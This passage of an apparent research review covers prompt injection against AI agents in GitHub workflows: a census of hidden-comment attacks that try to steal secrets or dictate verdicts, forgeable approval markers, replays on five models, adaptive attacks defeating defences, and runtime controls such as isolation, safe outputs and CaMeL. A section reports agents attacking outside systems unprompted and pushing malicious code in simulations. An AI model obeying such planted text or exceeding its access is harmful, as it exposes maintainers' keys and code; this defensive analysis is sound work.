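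It isn't clear how many of the attackers meant harm. Six attacks tried to send data to services that security researchers often use to demonstrate vulnerabilities, and several of the targeted projects pay for vulnerability reports. The attackers mostly used established accounts, with a median age of 2.8 years at the time of the attack among the 35 attacks whose author still had an account. Nakibly and Babo count the six cases as attacks because the services can receive real secrets. That is reasonable for measuring attempts, but it makes the total of 43 a poor estimate of criminal activity.

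Two of the attacks, on 3 and 4 April 2026, targeted the issue labeller in OpenAI's Codex repository, the workflow that Wang and colleagues used as their main example a month later. Both tried to get information from the machine running the agent. The census records what people posted, so it can't show whether the agent complied.

On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact. The account behind the bait issues had deleted seven of them, and only one targeted project, a Microsoft repository, had removed an attack. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so an agent that searches old issues for duplicates could still read the attack months later.

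### Markers that outsiders could imitate

Two thirds of the findings were messages from projects to their own agents. One project runs several worker agents that share a list of issues. A worker claims an issue by posting a hidden comment under it, then waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The worker leaves the issue alone if another worker claimed it earlier. The comments let the workers coordinate without an extra server.

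This practice grew quickly. In June 2026, the crawl found 1.9 such markers per million new issues and pull requests, in 11 projects. By September, it found 10.1 per million, in 69 projects. Attacks did not grow comparably. The monthly counts from June to September, excluding the bait issues, were 4, 5, 8 and 4.

The markers are plain text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can write an identical one. A false claim could make the workers skip an issue. Forty-seven markers in ten projects would be more useful to an attacker, because they record an approval, readiness to merge or a bypassed check.

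A program that reads markers can guard against forgeries by checking who posted the comment, which GitHub records. Nakibly and Babo didn't examine whether the projects do this, and they found no attack that copied a project's real marker. The forged note in Microsoft's repository used a format that its author had invented. The markers are therefore a plausible weakness, but there is no known case of anyone exploiting them. The growth figures also rest on few projects, since five account for 56% of all the markers found.

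The risk depends on what reads the marker. An ordinary script reads 533 of the 1,519 markers, and a check on the author is simple to add there and will work every time. A language model reads the other 986 as instructions. Telling the model to trust only maintainers would leave the decision to the model, so the check belongs in the software that assembles its input.

### Replaying the 43 attacks

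Nakibly and Babo tested whether the attacks could work by giving each one to five current models. Each model received a short description of its job, the title and full text of the item, and four imitation tools for running a command, reading a file, adding labels and commenting. They recorded the tool calls in the model's first response but did not run them. They then repeated each test with the HTML comments removed.

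| Model | Followed the attack (of 43) | Returned no answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed eight attacks (19%), one of them only partly. It followed seven of the 17 attacks aimed at triage agents (41%). Companies tend to choose small, cheap models for jobs that run on every new issue, so the 41% rate is more relevant to a labelling agent than the overall rate. Luna followed four of the eight attempts to dictate a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. The eight attacks it followed included both of those on OpenAI's labeller.

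The zeros are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Each model got one try at each attack. By GitInject's method, zero successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 8.2%, and the attacks weren't a random sample. The test also stopped after one response, so it could miss an attack that takes several steps. On the other hand, a real workflow may have restrictions that the imitation tools lacked.

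Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of 43 runs, which blocks the attack but leaves the issue without a label. That might be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop a triage agent from working. The model still failed to answer in six runs after the researchers had removed the hidden text.

With HTML comments removed, no model followed any of the 43 attacks. This result follows almost directly from the design, because the researchers had selected attacks whose instructions were in HTML comments and didn't count actions that the model also took without the hidden text. The replay doesn't measure how well removing comments would work against an attacker who writes the same instructions in plain view. Removing all comments would also delete markers and notices that many projects rely on, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only the hidden text that outsiders wrote.

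### Why the two rates can't be compared

Dividing 496 by 13,392 gives 3.7%, and 43 attacks in 142.7 million items is one in 3.3 million. These two figures can't be multiplied together to estimate how often a project loses control of an agent.

| | Exposed workflows | Attempted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| What one unit is | A workflow file | An issue, pull request or comment |
| Which units count | Those that use an AI component | Public items, whether or not the project runs an agent |
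| Time covered | A snapshot from spring 2026 | August 2025 to September 2026 |
| Result | 3.7% | One in 3.3 million |
| Would the model obey? | Not tested | Tested offline on five models |

An exposed workflow stays exposed until somebody changes it and may read thousands of issues in that time, whereas an attack is a single event. If people opened another hundred million issues in projects without agents, the attack rate per issue would fall, but exposed workflows would be no safer.

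The exposure rate also depends on the denominator. The 496 are 0.6% of the 78,477 workflow files in that study's repositories, while 440 of the 10,792 repositories, or 4.1%, had a confirmed flaw. For conventional workflow flaws, UT Austin RSOC's *A free GitHub account was all it took* describes a scan by the security company Novee that found a dangerous misconfiguration in more than 300 of about 30,000 prominent repositories, or roughly 1%. Novee scanned prominent projects in general, while the AI study selected projects that use AI components, so the difference doesn't show that AI makes a workflow four times as risky.

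The share of exposed projects that attackers try to attack in a year would be a more useful figure, but the published data allow only a rough estimate. The attacks appeared in 32 repositories, 11 of which belonged to the account with the bait issues. Even if the other 21 were all among the 440 repositories with a confirmed flaw, attackers would have tried hidden text on fewer than 5% of those 440.

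The attempts are also spread unevenly across repositories. Google's Gemini CLI repository, the subject of Aikido's demonstration, received four of the 43 attacks between March and August 2026. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the first and last of those four attacks are about 7,300 numbers apart. That is roughly one attack per 1,800 items, well over a thousand times the GitHub average of one in 3.3 million. Measuring from the first attack to the last exaggerates the rate, but a prominent project with a public AI workflow should clearly not plan around the average.

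### What the census misses

The 43 attacks are a minimum, because the census leaves out visible instructions. It therefore excludes the injected issue title that probably led to the unauthorised Cline release, perhaps the attack with the most serious known consequences. The census also omits commit messages, code and agents' guidance files, so it excludes the replaced CLAUDE.md in the hackerbot-claw campaign. Datadog found malicious issues and pull requests from that campaign in two of its own public repositories, neither of which is on the census's list.

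Deleted and edited items are another gap. If an attacker deletes an issue before the crawl reaches it, the crawl cannot collect it. The injected title at Cline survives only because GH Archive had a copy, and that archive has become much less complete. In August 2026, it held about 2% of the issues that the crawl recorded, so a similar attack today would probably leave no public trace. The census also depends on the archive for comments, and the archive has had no pull request descriptions since October 2025.

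The models that sorted the hidden text may have missed some attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna, which did the initial screening, followed eight attacks in the replay. The researchers had marked the text as data and told Luna not to obey it, but any attack that still misled Luna would be missing from the results.

The researchers also excluded 30 items that planted shell commands for a workflow to run without an AI agent. The exclusion fits their subject, but such attacks may be more common than attacks on agents. Owen's *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (2026) reports that Radware found at least 83 of them in 61 repositories. That is nearly twice the number of attacks on agents in the whole census. Jornal 24 Horas' *Ataques em massa miram repositórios no GitHub; 61 atingidos em 1 hora* (2026) reports that 67 of the attacks appeared within 43 minutes on 1 September. In two cases,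 Radware found evidence that the commands ran.

Stolen credentials give attackers far greater reach. In a campaign that began on 10 November, an attacker used 4,837 compromised accounts to open test pull requests in 61,764 repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026). Malware ran in more than 1,800 of those repositories and sent the attacker the secrets it found. The accounts already had write access, so the attacker didn't need a model to follow planted text.

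## Training models to resist injected instructions, and the limits found in tests

Nakibly and Babo replayed 43 real attacks against five models with no other safeguard to block harmful tool calls, and four of the models followed none of the attacks. Training probably accounts for most of this resistance. Developers have trained models to resist injected instructions since about 2024, and their newest models resist far more injections than older ones did. How far a project can rely on this resistance depends on how well it holds up against repeated attempts.

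### How training changes a model's response

The software that calls a model assigns a role to each part of the input, such as developer instructions, user request or tool result. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks instructions by role and puts tool results lowest. The trainers give the model conflicting instructions and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. If the labelling agent fetches an old issue that tells it to post a key, the trained model should treat that sentence as part of a bug report and not act on it.

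The instruction hierarchy works only if each piece of text is given the right role. The issue labeller in OpenAI's Codex repository copies each new issue into the prompt, so a stranger's text gets the same role as the maintainer's request. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md as the project's own guidance, whoever wrote it. A model that applied the hierarchy perfectly could therefore still obey a guidance file written by a stranger, which may help explain why GitInject's attacks worked much better when placed in guidance files.

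Preference training uses pairs of answers instead. SecAlign, a method that Chen and colleagues also published in 2024, takes an ordinary task and plants an unrelated instruction in its data. Each training example has a good answer, which does the task, and a bad answer, which obeys the planted instruction. Write x for the input, y₊ and y₋ for the good and bad answers, π for the model in training and π₀ for the original model. Training minimises

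loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

Here σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the original. At the start, the trained model and the original are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely than in the original model and the bad answer less likely. The bad answer's probability never reaches zero, and the model learns only from the kinds of input in its training set.

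OpenAI now trains its models against an automated attacker instead of the fixed examples. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes this attacker, GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained through self-play. GPT-Red plants text in the material the defending model reads during a task and earns a reward when the injection succeeds. When the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. OpenAI also trains the defender to keep completing legitimate tasks, since a model could otherwise resist every injection by refusing to work on issues at all.

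### The case for training

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

OpenAI also used an outside benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models. The benchmark contains 1,810 attacks from contests in early 2026. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged over the target behaviours, was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% for Sol. Because the safeguards were on, the 8.5% doesn't show the effect of training alone.

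Anthropic's models also improved on a Gray Swan benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, down from 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 20.0% in this comparison but 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the test conditions must have differed. Astra's 8.5% therefore can't be ranked directly against Opus 5's 2.0%.

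The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are treated as independent trials, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.9%, by the method GitInject's researchers used.

Google's models have improved the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst score in a public contest in late 2025. A year later, two of its successors had the best injection results in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models were close behind.

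Other companies' models give users much less protection. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A project that chooses a model for its price may get one that follows most of the instructions a determined attacker injects.

Training also helps projects whose owners have configured nothing. Wang and colleagues found that maintainers seldom add their own check on who can start a run, but every workflow that uses the vendor's default model gets a better one when the vendor updates that default. Workflows that specify an older model keep using it until someone edits them.

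Restricting permissions also does little to protect an agent whose job is to make a judgement. In GitInject, neither restricted tools nor the token setting stopped any of the four manipulated reviews, because an agent needs no special access to overlook a flaw. The forged note to Microsoft's triage classifier was likewise meant only to obtain a favourable verdict. Models need training to get better at discounting what strangers claim about their own contributions. Teaching them to rank instructions may not be enough, since planted text can mislead a reviewer with a false statement without giving any instruction.

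### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of that late-2025 contest. Gray Swan ran it over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes, and 464 people made about 272,000 attempts. The paper's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government AI institutes.

Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task, such as fixing a bug, and gave the participant one place to plant text, such as a comment or a pull request description. The participant had to make the agent take a specific harmful action. In most of the 41 scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide what had happened. A program checked the action and a language model graded the reply. Participants saw only random names for the models, so they couldn't target a company whose models they expected to be weak.

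Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Coding scenarios had the lowest average rate, at 2.5%, compared with 4.8% for agents that used other tools. Successful attacks on each model kept accumulating at a fairly steady pace, so participants apparently weren't running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its general capability, which partly supports training as a defense. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, for example, both score around 85% on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Training specifically to resist injections didn't guarantee a good result, since Meta's SecAlign-70B, an open-weight model built for that purpose, had a notably higher attack success rate than the Claude and GPT models.

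The 0.5% figure understates the risk to a CI pipeline because it counts only attempts in which Opus 4.5 both took the harmful action and concealed it in its reply. When the model took the action, its reply passed the concealment test only 23.7% of the time, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. Concealment matters when a person is reading the agent's replies. If the labelling agent leaks a key overnight, the key is already exposed by the time someone reads about it in the log.

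The contest also made attacks easier than they often are, because participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attack, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. This caveat matters less for public repositories, where anyone can read the workflow files. Some of the attackers in Nakibly and Babo's census had clearly done so.

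After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks in this set that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.

This asymmetry affects how to read the system cards. The Gray Swan attacks used on Astra came from contests that ended months before its release, and nobody revised them in response to Astra's behavior. If attacks on weaker models seldom work on stronger ones, an old collection will make a strong new model look safer than it would against an attacker targeting it directly. Gray Swan also gives each developer the contest attacks on its own models. This is good for security, but a developer could train on attacks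 very similar to the later test items.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew which defence they faced. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. In the new tests, an attacker proposed some text, received a score for how well it worked, then kept the best candidates and revised them. A program ran this loop in some tests, and in others more than 500 people competed to break the defences by hand.

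Ten of the defences were relevant to prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Training on injected examples | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Preference training | 96% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the trusted text in the prompt | Over 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Over 90% |
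| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knew the method |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Bypassed in every case |

MetaSecAlign had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, so it looked about as resistant on that test as Opus 5 does on Gray Swan's. The 96% came from a different attacker on the same kind of agent tasks. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time.

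The experiment doesn't show that runtime defences work better than training, because the detectors are runtime defences and they failed too. Every defence in the table depends on a model reacting correctly to hostile text. None of them works by removing a permission or a credential, so the results don't show how well that approach would hold up.

They may not carry over to the newest models either. StruQ and MetaSecAlign learned from attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues write that, in earlier work on image recognition, only training that searched for new attacks as it went produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. Training with GPT-Red comes much closer to this. But OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to measure its resistance to injection. For its tests of jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help from a model, OpenAI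 kept some attackers out of the training. The system card describes no such separation for the injection test, so the 99.79% score may partly reflect Astra's familiarity with GPT-Red's attacks.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no tight limit on the attacker's computing budget, and they gave some attackers the detector's confidence score. A stranger on GitHub has neither advantage, but can copy a public workflow and pay for access to the same model. The stranger can then practise in private, as Khan did with a copy of Cline's repository, so the project's maintainers see only the version that worked.

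More recent tests have moved from models alone to complete products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds of Gray Swan's contest between January and August 2026, and a three-week bounty for injections against agents in the software that customers use. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the relaunched contest has $300,000 in prize money. The contests and the bounty should be more informative than a fixed benchmark because participants can adapt to the defences.

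Vendors' own claims need more care. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider and says no other known benchmark has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% attack success rate against that model contradicts the second claim but supports the general point that no leading model is immune.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt works with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

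1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each injection attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, a developer would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.026%, or one in 3,900.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The next table applies the formula to the single-attempt rates published for four Claude models and compares the answers with the published results. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures are as quoted by Schneier on Security.

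| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates every time, and by more as the number of attempts increases. The main reason is that an average rate mixes easy targets with hard ones. Suppose attacks work a quarter of the time in two scenarios out of 100 and never in the other 98. The average is 0.5%, as in the calculation above. But 200 attempts on every scenario would break only the two weak ones, which is 2% of scenarios, while the formula gives 63%.

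Opus 4.5's results in the public contest were uneven in this way. It faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 each. If participants had divided their attempts evenly and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, attackers would be expected to succeed at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in only 13. Participants didn't divide their attempts evenly, so the estimate of 30 is rough, though the gap is wide.

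Opus 4.6's resistance to injected instructions varied widely by setting. With extended reasoning on, an attacker given 200 attempts through a graphical interface had a 78.6% chance of succeeding without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

Owners can't tell from a published average whether their own workflow is one of the more vulnerable ones. Where attacks succeed a quarter of the time, ten attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success. The real risk is higher because attackers learn from their failures, an effect that tests with a fixed set of attacks don't measure.

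### What developers and public bodies conclude

No major developer claims to have eliminated prompt injection. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. OpenAI's later system card calls Astra its most robust model to date, which falls short of claiming immunity. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% attack success rate in Anthropic's adaptive tests as a meaningful risk.

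Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* says that prompt injection "cannot be solved by system prompts alone". Google combines checks inside the model with separate detectors. Because no detector catches everything, it also sets fixed rules on where the agent can send data.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre counts training among the measures that reduce the risk of prompt injection without removing it. He suggests that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. He also fears a repeat of what happened after SQL injection became known, when companies built thousands of vulnerable websites and suffered breaches as a result.

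The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is involved less directly. Staff of its AI centre, CAISI, co-authored the paper on the public contest. The paper calls for defences in the design of the whole system as well as in the model. It has authors from several companies and two governments, so it isn't a statement of NIST policy.

It is well documented that training isn't enough, but the stronger claim that defenders now rely more on runtime controls than on training is mostly assertion. David C comes closest to supporting it when he asks designers to focus more on safeguards that don't depend on a language model. But he contrasts these safeguards with keeping malicious text away from the model, not with training it. OpenAI takes the opposite position, at least for misbehaviour in general, calling alignment of the model "the primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer.

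Supporting the claim would require a comparison of spending, staff or installed controls, and none of these organisations publishes one. In Wang and colleagues' study, maintainers rarely added their own checks, which suggests that many projects rely on the model and the vendor's defaults, regardless of what experts advise.

### Agents that nobody injected

Containment is also justified because agents have attacked outside systems without any planted instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on difficult problems from a hacking benchmark. OpenAI then built a test with decoy targets outside the assigned task. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that a zero on this test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary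 elsewhere, and other tests support this caution. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Astra invented identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. The tests touched no real systems. Training a model to ignore injected instructions can't prevent this behaviour, since no one injected any, but a runner that can't reach the outside system would stop the agent whether or not its instructions were injected.

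## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do at runtime

A hijacked agent can do harm only through the tools, credentials and outputs its owner has given it. The test of a runtime defence is whether it still limits what the agent can do after the model has obeyed the attacker. The detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke fail this test because they need a model to react correctly to hostile text. A read-only repository token still works, because GitHub's servers reject changes whatever the model proposes.

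Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to decide which capabilities to remove from an agent. In one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. Unlike Willison's lethal trifecta, the rule also covers harm that doesn't involve stealing data.

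The labelling agent has to read strangers' issues and change something on GitHub, so under this rule it can't have sensitive access. Owners can easily overlook such access. Cline's triage agent seemed to have no access to the release process, but it shared a cache with the release workflow. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to giving programs the least access they need, and doesn't expect it to prevent lesser harms such as misinformation in an agent's reply.

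### Triggers and tokens

Blocking a workflow run before it starts prevents an attacker from hijacking it. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) opened a public preview of central rules for starting workflows. An administrator lists the people and events that may start them, and GitHub checks the list before each run. The administrator can use one rule to ban `pull_request_target` across an organisation, even where a workflow file still uses it. A trial mode shows what a rule would block before it takes effect. Maintainers seldom add such checks themselves, so a central rule could protect many workflows that nobody would have fixed individually.

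These rules control who starts a run, but not who wrote the text it reads. In Guan's attack on Copilot, a trusted person assigned the agent an issue that a stranger had written. A project that wants strangers' bug reports labelled also has to let strangers start the labeller.

During a run, the agent's token limits what it can do on GitHub. If the token can only read issues, the agent can't use it to change code, even when an attacker fully controls the agent. But read access is enough to leak data, as GitLost showed, so the owner has to limit which repositories the token covers as well as whether it can write.

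### Keeping keys out of the agent's environment

In an ordinary GitHub Actions job, all the steps share one environment, so an agent with a shell can look for any key the job holds. GitHub built Agentic Workflows, the product in the GitLost demonstration, to separate the agent from the keys. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design that assumes the agent will try to read, write and send things it shouldn't. The design divides the work among containers, which are closed-off environments on the same runner:

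- The agent's container holds no keys.
- A proxy holds the key to the AI service and forwards the agent's requests to the model.
- An MCP gateway holds the credentials for MCP servers and starts the servers in containers of their own.
- A firewall lets traffic out only to domains on the owner's list.

A hijacked agent that searches its container will then find no key. This would probably have prevented the thefts Aikido and Guan demonstrated, because in those the agent and the keys shared an environment.

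The proxy protects the key from theft, but GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns owners not to rely on the proxy to authenticate arbitrary code running inside the agent's container. A hijacked agent can therefore probably still use the key through the proxy to send the model extra requests at the owner's expense while the run lasts.

Isolation also makes a coding agent less useful, because the agent needs compilers and other programs installed on the runner. As a compromise, GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the runner's files and hides selected folders by covering them with empty ones. Someone has to keep the list of hidden folders complete. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code failed in Microsoft's test because it did not cover one tool. GitHub's isolation also depends on there being no exploitable flaw in the runner's operating system, the container software, the firewall or the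 gateway.

A network limit prevents an agent from sending data straight to an attacker's server, and OWASP recommends such limits for CI runners in general. The limit can't prevent a leak through GitHub, because the agent needs access to GitHub for its work. The keys Guan stole came back in comments and commits, so what the agent writes to GitHub needs a separate control.

### Writes that a separate job applies

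In Agentic Workflows, the agent asks for a change and a different job makes it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* calls these requests "safe outputs". They work as follows:

1. The owner declares which kinds of change the agent may request, such as one comment or up to three pull requests.
2. The agent runs with read-only permissions. When it wants to change something, it calls a tool that only records the request.
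3. After the agent has finished, ordinary software drops requests that the owner didn't declare or that exceed the limit. It also cleans the text, for instance by removing links to sites that aren't on the permitted list.
4. A second AI agent examines the remaining requests for leaked secrets, malicious code and injection attempts. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, this check runs automatically whenever the owner has configured safe outputs.
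5. A job with write permission for that kind of change carries out the request.

Only the fourth step relies on a model's judgement. The attacker may have influenced the text that the model reads, so an owner should treat this step as an extra obstacle and plan for the possibility that it fails.

The fixed checks limit the kind and number of changes, but a permitted comment can still contain a false statement, and a permitted pull request can still contain a flaw. When GitHub announced the technical preview of Agentic Workflows, it promised that they would never merge a pull request automatically. GitHub's current documentation for safe outputs, however, describes an experimental option that merges pull requests once they pass the owner's policy checks. If an owner turns it on, code may be merged without anyone having read it.

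### Filtering text by its author

GitHub filters an agent's input by author, whereas most input filters look for suspicious wording. When the agent fetches an issue or comment through the MCP gateway, the gateway removes any content whose trust level is below a set minimum before it reaches the model. The strictest level, "merged", admits only merged pull requests and commits on the default branch. "Approved" adds content from owners, members and collaborators, "unapproved" adds content from outside contributors, and "none" admits content from anyone the owner hasn't blocked.

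*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, argues that filtering by wording becomes a contest with attackers who keep rephrasing. Integrity filtering relies on the author's standing in the repository, which a stranger can't change by rewording an issue. It doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over a maintainer's account, because GitHub still marks that account's comments as approved.

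The author filter helps the labelling agent least. Many people who report bugs have no earlier connection with the project, so this agent needs the filter level "none". GitHub recommends that level for public data and spam detection, and only if someone reviews the agent's output before it is applied. A project that labels strangers' issues automatically gets no protection from the filter and has to rely on the limits on output.

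GitHub also says the filter acts on tool calls, while a different component cleans the text of the event that started the run. So owners who want to exclude strangers should restrict the trigger as well.

### Rules on where information may flow

Filtering by author is half of an older technique called information-flow control. GitHub Next describes a version in which every item and every agent carries two sets of tags. Secrecy tags record where data came from, such as a particular private repository. Integrity tags record how far to trust it. Write S for a set of secrecy tags and I for a set of integrity tags. The agent may read an item only if

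S(item) ⊆ S(agent) and I(item) ⊇ I(agent)

and may write to a destination only if

S(agent) ⊆ S(destination) and I(destination) ⊆ I(agent)

In GitLost, the agent could read a private repository, so S(agent) would have contained that repository's tag. A public issue has no secrecy tags, so the first half of the write rule would fail and the gateway would refuse the comment without inspecting its text.

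GitHub's gateway applies integrity tags to what the agent reads, but it only records secrecy tags and doesn't enforce them yet. GitHub Next acknowledges that it can't prevent leaks between repositories, so the check that GitLost lacked is still only planned. The table shows how much else depends on the owner.

| What the owner may expect | What GitHub provides by default | What can weaken or remove it |
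|---|---|---|
| The agent can't write to the repository | Read-only agent; separate jobs write | Custom jobs, or giving the agent write access |
| The agent sees only trusted people's text | "Approved" minimum in public repositories; no minimum in private ones | Lowering the minimum so that the agent can read strangers' issues |
| The agent reads only the repositories it needs | Every repository the token covers | A broad token, with no list of permitted repositories |
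| Data can't leave for other sites | Only listed domains are reachable | Each domain the owner adds |
| The agent makes only the declared changes | Limits on kind and number, plus some automatic status reports | Declaring outputs the task doesn't need |
| Private text stays off public pages | No enforced rule | A token for private repositories and a public output in the same workflow |

GitHub's compiler, which turns the owner's description into a workflow, catches some mistakes. In strict mode, it rejects write permissions for the agent and wildcards in the list of domains, but it can't check whether a task needs a token for a private repository.

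### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 to apply such rules inside the agent loop. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" idea, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to summarise the newest issue and send the summary to a colleague, Dana.

1. The planning model reads the maintainer's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but never the issue. It writes a short program that fetches the issue, has it summarised and sends the summary to Dana.
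2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the issue and stores the text where the planning model can't see it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the issue and returns a summary.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may read it. The summary inherits the labels of the issue.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against a policy. It might allow this message because Dana may read the issue, and refuse one that contained private data for somebody outside the project.

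If the issue contains planted instructions, the quarantined model may follow them and return a false summary. But the program has no step that fetches a key, and nothing in the issue can add one. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states that an injection "can only make an answer wrong".

A wrong answer can still leak data if the plan sends it somewhere, so CaMeL needs the labels too. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example without labels, in which the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply and the plan sends it. The labels also have to account for the program's decisions. If the program behaves differently depending on whether a private value is 0 or 1, an observer can learn the value from that behavior.

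CaMeL assumes that the maintainer's request is honest, that the interpreter has no flaws and that somebody has written a suitable policy. It also trusts the tool descriptions, which the planning model reads, so a poisoned description from a malicious MCP server would reach the one model that CaMeL is supposed to protect. The planner also has to write its program before the data is read. This works for a request to summarise and send, but poorly for fixing a bug, where each step depends on what the agent finds in the code.

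### How well CaMeL works

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL was much more secure than tool filtering and marked prompts on the AgentDojo benchmark, with a comparatively small drop in completed tasks.

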